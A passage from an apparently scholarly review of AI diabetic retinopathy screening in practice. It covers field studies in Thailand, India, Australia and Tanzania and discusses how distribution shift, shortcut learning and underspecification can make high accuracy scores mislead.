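Sensitivity and specificity don't measure any of these problems, because the calculation usually leaves out rejected photographs and always leaves out patients who stay away. Explaining the network's grades wouldn't have solved the problems either. A short message saying why the software had rejected a photograph, for instance because one side was too dark, would probably have helped the nurses more than a heat map.

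### The same network beside Thai specialists

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) describes a prospective study run over much the same period at nine primary care sites in Thailand's national screening programme. The network graded the photographs of 7,651 patients immediately. Regional retina specialists then re-read every image as a safety measure, and a panel of retina specialists set the reference standard. The table gives the results for vision-threatening disease.

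| | Network | Specialists who re-read the images |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 79.2% | 75.6% |

On these figures, the network came closer to superhuman accuracy than any system in the American and London head-to-head tests. Among 100 people with vision-threatening disease, it would miss about nine and the specialists about 15, with nearly the same rate of false alarms. A gap in sensitivity this large would be unlikely to arise by chance alone (p = 0.024).

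Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues nevertheless conclude only that the network performs similarly to retina specialists. That caution seems right for a single study that Google helped to fund and Google staff helped to write. The researchers also excluded people already diagnosed with severe disease and people whose eyes could not be photographed, so the test conditions were somewhat easier than those in a clinic.

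The study referred 2,412 patients to hospital, or 31.5% of the total. These included patients whose photographs were ungradable or whose eyesight was poor, and a hospital has to see all of them. A specificity above 95% therefore doesn't mean that few people will make an unnecessary trip.

### Six hundred thousand patients in India

Google's network has been in routine use longest in southern India, where the Aravind eye hospitals and their partner sites have screened more than 600,000 people with it. Brant and colleagues checked a random sample of 4,537 of these patients, a little under 1%, from 45 sites between 2019 and 2023. They selected photographs about once a quarter, one per patient, and three American ophthalmologists graded each one.

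In the sample, sensitivity for severe or proliferative disease was 97.0% and specificity was 96.4%. All 146 patients with disease this severe met the criteria for referral, though zero misses among 146 people can't rule out a low miss rate. Brant and colleagues estimate that the programme has referred at least 22,200 such patients since 2019. They cite figures showing that half of untreated eyes with severe proliferative disease go blind within five years.

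About half of all positive results for severe disease were false alarms, but this matters less because the programme refers anyone with moderate disease or worse, so some of those wrongly graded as severe would have needed an appointment anyway. Counting macular swelling as well as severe disease raises the positive predictive value to 67.9%. The system was worse at detecting this wider group. It failed to refer 3.7% of them, or about 15 of 398 patients, and those it missed had macular swelling.

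For the main analysis, Brant and colleagues also calculated sensitivity and specificity without the 13.1% of the sample that the ophthalmologists found ungradable for retinopathy. They had already dropped any photograph on which the three graders could not agree. Disagreement is most likely in borderline cases, so the published accuracy is probably somewhat higher than it would be in a clinic. Staff of Google and its sister company Verily, which developed and marketed the system, wrote the study with doctors from Aravind.

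The system rejected 20.9% of the photographs, almost exactly the share it had rejected in the Thai clinics. It rejected 947 photographs and the ophthalmologists rejected 596, so a person could have graded at least 351 of those the system refused. Its developers had chosen a strict setting so that the grading network would receive clearer images. Rejection was more common among older people, with a rate of 32.5% above the age of 60 and 14.9% below it.

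The programme refers patients with ungradable photographs, so leaving them out of the analysis hides unnecessary referrals more than missed disease. If each patient's referral had depended only on the sampled photograph, the system would have referred at least 1,621 of the 4,537 people to an ophthalmologist, more than one in three, including 947 solely because of image quality.

Other clinics have had similar or worse trouble with ungradable images. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) lists the share of ungradable images in several field studies. It was 29.4% and 35.0% in two American studies, zero at an American diabetes centre for young people, and 58.3% in a recent Thai study of Google's system. The clinics in the Thai study began using drops to widen pupils partway through.

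Brant and colleagues believe theirs is the first large report on how any approved AI device for eye disease has performed after release. It appeared in March 2025, nearly seven years after the FDA authorised IDx-DR. London made continuing audits a condition for trusting black-box systems, but if Brant and colleagues are right, hardly any company had published one. American clinics had also used AI screening too rarely to give auditors much to examine. In a database covering 107 million patients, the billing code for AI eye screening appeared only 3,440 times from 2019 to 2023.

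### Cheaper cameras and unfamiliar patients

Google's network had well-funded partners and a decade of development. Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, tested systems that an Indian public health service could buy. They invited five companies to grade photographs from a low-cost camera, taken without drops to widen the pupils. One declined, and another, whose algorithm had FDA approval, left after an interim analysis showed low specificity.

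The other three systems graded both eyes of 250 people near Chandigarh. The reference grader found retinopathy in 133 of the 500 eyes, while one of the systems reported it in 446. Sensitivity ranged from 60% to 80%, and specificity from 14% to 96%. Duggal and colleagues chose the system with the highest specificity, which found only 68.4% of the eyes with retinopathy. Its developers spent four months adding severity grades and making other changes before the team installed it at a community health centre in rural Punjab.

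At the health centre, the system screened 343 people. For referable disease, its sensitivity was 78.9% and its specificity was 98.1%. It detected macular swelling in only 9 of the 34 eyes that had it. For retinopathy of any severity, the published table gives a sensitivity of 99.6% and a specificity of 64.7%, but these two figures appear to be swapped. The system found retinopathy in 124 eyes and the graders found it in 189, so the system's sensitivity cannot have been above 66%.

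Unlike the system used in Thailand, this one rejected too few poor photographs. Graders judged 50 eyes ungradable, 21 of which had cataracts, while the system rejected only four eyes. It therefore gave a result for at least 46 eyes that the graders thought could not be assessed. A patient in Punjab might go home with an all-clear based on a picture that showed very little, whereas a blurred picture in Thailand might lead to a needless journey.

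Referral worked less well than grading. The health centre referred 64 people, and the team reached 28 by phone a month later. Even perfect grading would have done little for most of them. Nine had acted on the advice to see an ophthalmologist, but five of those had gone to a facility with no eye care. One person had received laser treatment and one had been advised to have injections. The most common reason people gave for not going was the harvest.

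In a much larger Indian study, field workers with little training visited homes in 20 regions and photographed 11,199 people with handheld cameras, again without drops. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* reports that the algorithm had been trained on photographs that experts took with fixed cameras through dilated pupils. Its sensitivity for referable disease was about 72% and its specificity about 86%. Networks often lose accuracy when the camera or the patients change, and in this study the cameras, patients and photographers all differed from those in the training data.

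The drop is not inevitable. *A Real-World Comparison of Three Deep-Learning Systems for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Drinkwater, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a test conducted from a mobile clinic in the Pilbara, a remote part of Western Australia. Of the 94 participants, 70% were First Nations people, a group that seldom appears in training data. Staff used an automated table-top camera and widened participants' pupils when necessary. All three systems graded the same 188 photographs without any adjustment for the local population.

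| System | Sensitivity, referable disease | Specificity | Photographs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARDA (Google) | 100% | 94.8% | 4 |
| RetCAD | 97.4% | 97.0% | 9 |
| SELENA+ | 91.7% | 80.8% | 24 |

Google's system rejected about 2% of these photographs, a tenth of its rate in Thailand and southern India. The 100% sensitivity is uncertain because only 39 photographs showed referable disease, and the confidence interval extends down to 91%. Google's system also worked under easier conditions than the other two, which graded patients on the spot. Drinkwater and colleagues had to run Google's later in batches because it did not connect to the clinic's software.

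Developers in Singapore trained SELENA+ largely on photographs of Chinese people. Drinkwater and colleagues suggest that this may explain its lower specificity in a mostly First Nations group, but their own breakdown fits that explanation poorly. Specificity was higher among First Nations participants (89.6%) than among the others (66.7%). The numbers are small, and something else about the photographs may be responsible.

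### The Tanzanian trial

SELENA+ was the weakest of the three systems in the Pilbara, but it has the best evidence that patients benefit. In October 2026, the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) announced the results of a randomised Tanzanian trial in *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care*. *The Lancet Global Health* published the full paper, by Charles Cleland and others.

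Tanzania has 0.8 ophthalmologists per million people, compared with a world average of 31.7. In the Kilimanjaro region, a mobile team used to photograph patients at diabetes clinics and take the pictures back to the referral hospital, where a trainee ophthalmologist graded them. Patients got their results by text message or phone call some weeks later. Only 42% of those referred came to the hospital. Cleland, Bascaran and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania*, point out that some older and poorer patients had no phone, so the team could not reach them.

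The trial team chose its software with the Thai clinics in mind. *Implementing an artificial intelligence system into a diabetic eye screening programme* (Cleland, Makupa and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team wanted a system that worked without an internet connection, partly because Tanzanian privacy law restricts sending patients' images to servers abroad. SELENA+ ran on a laptop and had achieved a sensitivity of 92.3% and a specificity of 89.0% in a published test from neighbouring Zambia. The programme's photographer learned to use it in less than an hour.

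The trial enrolled 2,378 people at 24 hospitals and randomly assigned them to one of two pathways. In the AI pathway, the software graded the photographs within seconds, and a member of the screening team gave the patient the result and advice face to face. In the standard pathway, a trainee ophthalmologist graded the photographs later, and patients got the result and advice by phone, typically after two to four weeks. Staff in both pathways used the same script to explain what retinopathy is, that it can destroy sight, how referral works, and that safe and effective treatment exists.

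Experienced graders from the English screening programme also assessed all the photographs, without seeing the other grades. Their grades were the standard for who needed referral. The main question was how many of those people attended the specialist eye clinic within eight weeks.

In the AI pathway, 35.9% of the people who needed a specialist saw one in time, compared with 18.2% in the standard pathway. According to the International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs*, those who attended came after an average of 10.9 days in the AI pathway and 36.9 days in the standard one. Even with the AI pathway, nearly two-thirds of the people who needed a specialist didn't see one in time.

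Much of the 26-day difference is the wait for results. If patients in the standard pathway got their results after two to four weeks, they then took about nine to 23 days to attend, which may not be much slower than the AI group. The wait also left them only four to six weeks before the eight-week limit, and the trial counted anyone who came later as absent. Cleland and colleagues chose eight weeks because a shorter limit would have favoured the AI pathway more.

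### What made people attend

The two pathways differed in who graded the photographs, when patients got their results, and whether they got them in person. The trial tested these differences together, so its results don't show how much each one contributed. The International Centre for Eye Health thinks the immediate result and the face-to-face advice may explain part of the difference in outcomes.

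Some rough arithmetic supports that view. A person who needs referral usually attends only if the grader spots the disease and the person then acts on the advice, so

share attending ≈ sensitivity × share of correctly referred people who attend.

If SELENA+ was as sensitive in Tanzania as in Zambia, about 39% of the people it correctly referred attended, since 0.92 × 0.39 is about 0.36. Nobody knew before the trial how accurate the trainees were, so poor grading in the standard pathway may account for some of the difference in attendance. If it accounted for all of the difference, 39% of the people the trainees correctly referred would also have attended, and the trainees would have had to miss more than half of those who needed referral.

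An earlier trial in Rwanda tested the effect of timing separately from that of grading. According to Leigh and colleagues, its researchers used an AI system to identify 275 people with referable disease. They gave half of them their results immediately and the others three to five days later, after a person had also graded the photographs. Of those told immediately, 51.5% attended, compared with 39.6% of those told later. Better grading can't explain this gap, because the same system had selected everybody. But the result only just reached statistical significance, and an effect close to zero remains possible.

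The Rwandan team told Fierce Biotech that an immediate result might help in several ways. While patients are still in the clinic, staff can show them a picture of their own retina and explain why further care matters. Some patients can see an ophthalmologist the same day, which saves them a second journey.

Leigh and colleagues combined the Rwandan trial with five other studies and found that people were 1.89 times as likely to attend after AI screening (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). They rated the certainty of the evidence as low. The table lists their six studies and the Tanzanian trial, which came too late for the review.

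| Study | Comparison group | Attended after AI screening | Attended in comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, young people (randomised) | Everyone with diabetes referred, without screening | 64% | 22% |
| United States, adults in primary care | Everyone with diabetes referred, without screening | 55% | 19% |
| United States, remote grading service | Human grading | 36% | 12% |
| China | Human grading | 78% | 58% |
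| Thailand | Human grading | 89% | 71% or 77% |
| Rwanda (randomised) | Same AI referral, told days later | 52% | 40% |
| Tanzania (randomised) | Human grading, told weeks later | 36% | 18% |

(For the Thai comparison group, the review gives one figure in a table and the other in its text.)

The first two rows show the largest gains, but they compare different kinds of patient. Patients referred after AI screening had just heard that something might be wrong with their eyes, while the comparison groups had only heard that people with diabetes should have a check-up. Higher attendance in the first group would be expected for that reason. Several studies also added reminders, scheduling calls or health advice to the AI pathway, which could have raised attendance even without the software.

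Leigh and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from redesigning the whole pathway, of which the software is one part. They add that an immediate result doesn't require AI, because a human grader in the clinic could provide one. That is true in a rich city with enough graders, but in northern Tanzania the software helped mainly by providing results in the clinic when no grader could be there.

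Accuracy still matters, even if it didn't produce most of the gain. A program that immediately referred every patient might do very well on the trial's main measure, but it would fill the eye clinic with people who don't need referral. At the accuracy SELENA+ showed in Zambia, screening 1,000 patients, of whom 100 need referral, would produce about 92 correct referrals and 99 false ones, which is already a heavy load for a country with so few ophthalmologists.

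Patients in the trial received an explanation of their disease, but not of the network's decision. SELENA+ displays only whether a patient is referable, without a severity grade or a reason, and the photographer who passed on the result had no way of knowing how the network had reached it. Attendance still doubled. This is good evidence that people will act on an opaque result when somebody they can question tells them what it means for their sight. The trial didn't test whether giving reasons for the result would have persuaded more of the 64% who stayed away. Judging by the replies from Punjab, distance, cost and work are more likely obstacles.

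Cleland and colleagues observe that photographers who have never counselled patients may now have to deliver a diagnosis and answer questions about it. They consider this counselling about as important as the software's performance, because even a nearly perfect result may not help a patient who doesn't understand it.

Cleland and colleagues also note that SELENA+ looks only for diabetic damage, so its accuracy figures don't cover other eye diseases. These are common in people over 50, who make up most of the programme's patients. A human grader who noticed signs of glaucoma in a photograph would normally refer the patient. The researchers therefore doubt that the programme can do without human graders until the software can detect other eye diseases as well.

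Tanzania's health ministry, which collaborated on the trial, has committed to introducing AI screening in several regions, although the trial was too small to measure the screening's effect on treatment or vision.

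## How a high accuracy score can hide a failure

The algorithm that Indian field workers took from house to house found only about 72% of referable disease, while Google's system identified all the referable photographs from the Pilbara. A test score measures a network's performance on one collection of photographs, and there are three reasons it can mislead people who use the network elsewhere. The new cases may differ from the test cases, which researchers call distribution shift. The network may rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. Or several ways of grading may fit the training data equally well, so which one the network learns depends on chance, a problem researchers call underspecification.

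### A change of camera

Distribution shift can affect the images, the share of people who have the disease, or the meaning of the label. These changes disturb different measures:

| What changes | Sensitivity and specificity | AUC | Predictive values and reported probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| The look of the images | May change | May change | May change |
| Only the share of people with the disease | Stay the same | Stays the same | Change |
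| The meaning of the label | Change | Usually changes | Change |

A new camera, undilated pupils or more pigment in the retina can all change how the images look. Tang (2026) examined the effect of the camera in *From Canon to Nikon*. Three eye centres in São Paulo took about 65% of the photographs with a Canon camera and the rest with a cheaper Nikon. Tang used a retinal foundation model, a large network that has learned general features of the retina from 75,000 photographs and needs only a small added classifier for each new task. Tang left the large network unchanged, trained the classifiers on Canon photographs, and tested them on new photographs from both cameras.

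| Task | Canon | Nikon |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting diabetic retinopathy (AUC) | 0.940 | 0.946 |
| Detecting macular swelling (AUC) | 0.952 | 0.952 |
| Detecting retinal damage from high blood pressure (AUC) | 0.864 | 0.690 |
| Detecting haemorrhages (AUC) | 0.804 | 0.569 |
| Grading the severity of retinopathy (weighted kappa) | 0.692 | 0.527 |

(Weighted kappa measures agreement on the grade, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.)

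The classifiers detected retinopathy and macular swelling equally well on photographs from both cameras, but they detected haemorrhages little better than chance on the Nikon photographs. A developer who checked only for retinopathy would have missed this. Image quality may also have contributed, since 18.6% of the Nikon photographs were inadequate, compared with 8.8% of the Canon ones.

Even the steady AUC for retinopathy can hide new errors, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a new camera lowers every score by 0.1, the order and the AUC stay the same. But a patient who would have scored 0.55 now scores 0.45, and a clinic with a threshold of 0.5 sends that patient home. A clinic that changes cameras therefore needs to check the errors at its own threshold.

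Training a foundation model on eye images doesn't guarantee that it will work well with unfamiliar equipment. Restrepo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS*, compared many large models on ten public sets of retinal photographs. For detecting retinopathy, models trained on general images had an average AUC of 0.867, while eye-specific models averaged 0.690. Across tasks, the gap was widest on the only set taken with a mobile device, although that set also differed from the others in its patients and labels.

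Restrepo and colleagues also gave some models that combine language and vision extra training on one set of photographs. Their accuracy improved on that set but changed unevenly on the others. Calibration was especially unpredictable. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often patients have the disease, so that about 70% of the patients given a 70% probability have it.

Defenders of testing see such results as a reason to test each camera and task separately, and Tang likewise recommends reporting results by camera. Grote uses them to argue against London's comparison with drugs, because a network can fail even in another hospital in the same city. Tang's figures partly support both sides. They show that a good result can carry over unchanged to a new camera, but the sharp drop in haemorrhage detection could not have been predicted from the retinopathy result.

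### A rarer disease or a different definition

Now suppose that the photographs look the same but fewer of the people screened have the disease. Sensitivity and specificity stay the same while predictive values change, as in the earlier example of severe disease. The correct probability for any given photograph changes too:

new odds of disease = old odds × (odds of disease among all patients in the new clinic ÷ the same odds in the old clinic).

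Suppose a network is trained on data from a clinic where 20% of patients have referable disease (odds of 1 to 4), and it gives one photograph a probability of 50% (odds of 1 to 1). The photograph has raised the odds fourfold. In a clinic where only 5% of patients have referable disease (odds of 1 to 19), the same photograph should get odds of 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%, but the network will still report 50%. Anyone who knows how common the disease is in both clinics can correct the figure without understanding the network.

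A study of pneumonia detection shows how large the effect can be. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They set its threshold to detect 95% of the pneumonia cases at each hospital where they tested it. Its specificity was similar at the NIH (24.7%) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York (21.2%). But pneumonia appeared in about 1% of the NIH X-rays and about a third of those from Mount Sinai, so its positive predictive value was 1.5% at the NIH and 40.1% at Mount Sinai.

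In practice, the severity of the disease often changes along with its prevalence, which changes sensitivity too. Suppose a retinal system detects 98% of advanced disease and 80% of early disease with damage at the macula. Its overall sensitivity is 84.5% if three-quarters of the referable patients have the early form, but 93.5% if only a quarter do. A place that has never had screening will probably have more advanced disease, so a system could have higher sensitivity there than in a well-screened city, and then seem to get worse as screening succeeds.

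The meaning of a label can also change while the photographs stay the same. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* calls this concept shift and gives the example of COVID-19 becoming a new cause of pneumonia. In retinal screening, it happens when a system moves to a service that defines referable disease differently. Suppose a network perfectly detects moderate or worse retinopathy, and a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 60 have moderate or worse retinopathy and 140 have mild retinopathy. If the clinic refers only the 60, the network's sensitivity is 100%. If the clinic refers everyone with any retinopathy, as the American veterans' service does, the same network finds 60 of 200 and its sensitivity is 30%.

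Inspecting the network wouldn't reveal this problem, because the network is doing what its developers trained it to do. Testing the network against local graders would reveal the misses, and comparing the two referral rules would explain them. But matching the written rules may not be enough. Restrepo and colleagues applied one definition of referable retinopathy to all the data sets that recorded it, and warn that this doesn't make the original graders' criteria equivalent.

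### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

Zech and colleagues tested whether neural networks that read chest X-rays work at hospitals whose X-rays they weren't trained on. They used 158,323 X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai and a hospital network in Indiana. A neural network trained on X-rays from both the NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

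The high score was misleading even for the two hospitals that supplied the training data. Within Mount Sinai alone the AUC was 0.805, and within the NIH alone it was 0.733. The combined figure was higher because telling the hospitals apart raised it. Mount Sinai supplied more than nine in ten of the X-rays with pneumonia but only about a fifth of those without it. A program that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would have had an AUC of 0.861.

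Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai. It used, among other things, the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to mark left and right. Removing the tokens wouldn't have solved the problem, because most regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital.

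To check that the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the researchers assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every group had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the share of cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new X-rays from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
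| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

Every increase in the home score went with a lower score in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia, but one would expect this pattern if the networks were learning to recognise the hospital.

Training and testing within one hospital does not fully solve the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether each X-ray came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

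The same thing could happen with retinal photographs if a developer took most of the diseased eyes from a hospital clinic and most of the healthy ones from a screening van with a different camera. A model is less likely to rely on a shortcut when the signs of disease are clear in the picture, but training still rewards using any extra clue that reduces the error.

### What exposed the COVID-19 networks

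Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected the disease accurately from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt networks of this kind to find out what they had learned. In the usual training data, the X-rays with COVID-19 came from one collection and those without it from another. In the version DeGrave and colleagues reproduced, the 408 positive X-rays came mostly from figures in scientific articles and other online sources, and the more than 112,000 negative ones came from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the disease perfectly.

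The networks lost half of their predictive performance when the researchers tested them on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also performed well on X-rays from the same source but badly on those from elsewhere, even though their positive and negative cases came from the same region.

DeGrave and colleagues then used heat maps to look for the cause. The maps often highlighted the lungs, but also the left and right markers, arrows that authors had drawn on the published figures, and the edges of the image. To test whether the markers mattered, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative X-ray and fell by a factor of nearly 300 for the positive one. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size usually had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders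 to the top of the image also raised the odds, because patients in the positive X-rays tended to be positioned that way.

Both sides of the debate can cite this study. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such systems in clinics. A defender of testing can answer that the external test exposed the failure before anyone had looked at a heat map, and that none of these networks would have met London's conditions. The heat maps suggested a cause, which an experiment with altered images then confirmed. Grote similarly thinks heat maps can reveal glaring shortcuts but don't give an overall understanding of the model.

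The half of the performance that remained in the external test is a harder problem for the defender, because some shortcuts work in more than one place. For instance, patients were positioned differently in positive and negative X-rays in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues also found that networks could recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals, so if more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, using sex as a shortcut could have raised both scores. They therefore warn that an external test can fail to detect a shortcut.

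Zech and colleagues explain why a shortcut that works everywhere may still be harmful. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so X-rays of collapsed lungs often show a tube. A network that has learned to look for the tube could score well on every hospital's records but miss untreated patients in the emergency department. Laser scars could cause the same problem in retinal screening. They mark eyes that doctors have already treated for new vessels, so a network that relied on them might miss untreated new vessels. The IDx-DR trial largely ruled out this kind of error without anyone inspecting the system, because it enrolled only people with no known retinopathy. But someone had to anticipate the error or happen to choose suitable patients.

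Developers can also look for shortcuts in the data before training. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each check for one kind of shortcut. These networks showed that image sharpness and contrast separated positive from negative cases in a public set of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three sets that medical professionals had curated. The method can find only the shortcuts that someone has trained a network to detect.

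Developers who find a shortcut may still be unable to remove its influence. One common remedy is to train a network to ignore differences between the data sources. Janizek told the University of Washington's computer science school, the Allen School (2021), that such techniques fail when the source predicts the disease perfectly. In that case, a network that ignored every difference between the sources would also have to ignore COVID-19.

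### Signals that people cannot see

Retinal photographs contain information that ophthalmologists didn't know was there, unlike a metal token or an arrow, which a person can see by looking closely. Poplin and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on data from 284,335 patients. The networks' average error was 3.26 years for age and 11.23 mmHg for systolic blood pressure. They distinguished men from women with an AUC of 0.97 and smokers from non-smokers with an AUC of 0.71. Ophthalmologists do no better than chance at judging sex from retinal photographs, according to evidence cited in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*.

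Other teams have confirmed the signal for sex, though it is weaker in some settings. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.80 in a varied group of clinic patients. The review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports that the network in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) correctly identified the sex of 86.5% of people from its original setting and 78.6% of people from elsewhere.

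Researchers can explain part of the signal that indicates a person's sex in retinal photographs. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that women's retinas look greener and bluer than men's and that their optic discs are more oval. A simple model using measurements of this kind reached an AUC of 0.779 in young adults. The rest of the signal is still unexplained, and *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* describes the features behind the networks' predictions as elusive even with heat maps.

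People who accept black boxes can cite this finding as a reason not to insist on familiar explanations. If a photograph reveals blood pressure through patterns nobody had noticed, it may also contain early signs of retinopathy that graders can't name, and a network limited to the items on the English grading form couldn't use them. But the finding also supports those who want explanations, because it means a network could rely on a shortcut that no ophthalmologist would notice in the photographs. It might, for instance, raise its score for every older eye because retinopathy was more common among older patients in its training data. It would then do well on average but miss disease in younger patients.

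Testers can look for this problem without knowing which patterns carry the signal by calculating error rates separately for each group. In the London study, the systems' sensitivity for advanced disease showed no systematic difference between men and women, which is good evidence that none of them relied heavily on sex to detect it. However, the check works only for traits that a service records. Most services record age and sex, but a network may have learned to use traits that nobody has thought to measure.

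### Ten networks with the same training

Networks trained on the same data all come to rely on hospital marks in the images in much the same way, so retraining on that data would not help. Underspecification, by contrast, means that two networks trained identically can behave differently at a new site.

A simplified example shows how. Suppose a network scores a spot in a photograph by the formula

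score = w₁ × darkness + w₂ × sharpness of outline,

and in all the training photographs the two features have equal values. Then only the sum of the weights matters. A network with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gives exactly the same scores as one with 0.1 and 0.9, and no test on similar photographs can distinguish them. Now a new camera makes every spot look paler, lowering its darkness by 0.3. The first network's scores fall by 0.27 and the second's by 0.03. Training starts from random weights, so the network's behaviour on the new camera is partly a matter of luck.

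D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that this happens with a real system for grading retinal photographs. They trained ten networks on the same American and Indian photographs with the same procedure, varying only the random starting weights for the last stage of training. They then tested all ten on 3,712 photographs from types of camera represented in the training data and on 287 from a type that was not.

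The ten AUCs were close together on the familiar cameras but had a larger standard deviation on the unfamiliar one. The smaller number of photographs from that camera is unlikely to explain the difference (z = 2.47, one-sided p = 0.007). D'Amour and colleagues also found that two of the networks had nearly the same calibration on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the fifth, so the same reported probability would have meant different things depending on which network a clinic received.

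The retinal result shows that the spread grew, but not that any of the ten networks would have been dangerous. A larger experiment with everyday photographs better shows how much networks can diverge. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 networks to name the main object in a photograph, and their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

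Tang's results on severity grading contain a similar case, although these classifiers differed by design. The type with the best score on Canon photographs, 0.692, fell to 0.527 on Nikon photographs. Another type scored 0.662 on the Canon and 0.716 on the Nikon. The Canon scores were too close to separate the two reliably, so a developer with only Canon photographs had no good reason to choose the second type. Changing the classifier solved the camera problem for this task, though Tang concludes that it doesn't do so consistently across tasks.

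A test on the unfamiliar camera would expose underspecification, and D'Amour and colleagues recommend explicit tests of every behaviour that an application requires. Defenders of testing can easily accept this recommendation, since they already want developers to test each new version before release. Random variation may partly explain why Hatherley found updates so hard to predict. Averaging several networks, as Krause and colleagues did with ten, should reduce the effect of luck, but it can't remove an error they all share.

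People who favour interpretable models can point out that in the simplified example, anyone who read the two weights would know which network depended on darkness. Nobody can do that with a network that has millions of weights. Built-in constraints also leave less to chance, and D'Amour and colleagues suggest that suitable constraints needn't lower the score on the standard test. But a constraint doesn't have to make a model readable, and training on a fifth camera would also have ruled out some of the bad solutions. Grote, who prefers interpretable design, accepts that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a network to work in new places. However, Grote doubts that larger and more varied data will be enough alone, because medical data sets are usually small and contain too many possible shortcuts to remove.

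### Detecting a shift and declining uncertain cases

Re-grading a sample of a working system's cases takes a steady supply of human labels, so several research groups have tried to detect shift from the images alone. One approach is to train a second network to tell recent photographs from those in the validation study. If it does better than chance, the photographs have changed in some way. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, evaluated three deep-learning detectors for monitoring systems after release.

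However, many detectable changes do no harm. A network can tell one hospital's X-rays from another's almost perfectly, so an alarm of this kind might sound constantly. The change between Tang's two cameras left the detection of retinopathy intact but ruined the detection of haemorrhages, and an alarm based on the photographs alone would have been the same for both tasks. It would also have missed a change in the definition of referable disease if the photographs had stayed the same. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) examine whether monitoring chest X-rays without labels identifies harmful changes or merely detectable ones.

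A system could also protect patients by leaving its least certain cases to a person. Mardhani (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, tested this with RETFound, another retinal foundation model. Mardhani added a small classifier that estimates its own uncertainty and trained it on APTOS, a public set of photographs. On 366 other photographs from that set, it missed three referable cases, for a sensitivity of 98%. When it declined the 73 photographs with the most uncertain predictions, it missed no referable cases among the rest.

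Mardhani then applied the same classifier, without retraining, to 1,878 photographs from a different public set, DDR. Its sensitivity fell to 27%, and it missed 616 of the 844 referable cases. The uncertainty estimate did worse than chance at catching these misses. Declining the most uncertain fifth of the photographs removed 97 of them and left 519 among the accepted photographs, while declining a fifth at random would have removed about 123.

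This uncertainty estimate is highest when the classifier gives a probability near 50%. If the classifier gives a diseased eye a probability near 0%, the prediction counts as certain, so nobody looks at the photograph again. Another measure of uncertainty did slightly better than random selection but still left 478 missed cases.

This was a small experiment with one foundation model, and it doesn't show how commercial systems would behave. It also doesn't show that declining cases is a bad idea. When Mardhani trained a different classifier on DDR photographs, declining the most uncertain fifth cut the misses on other DDR photographs from 129 to 72, while declining a random fifth would have left about 103. A clinic that wants to rely on a system's uncertainty estimates needs to test them on its own photographs, just as it would test the grades.

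## What a validation study can establish

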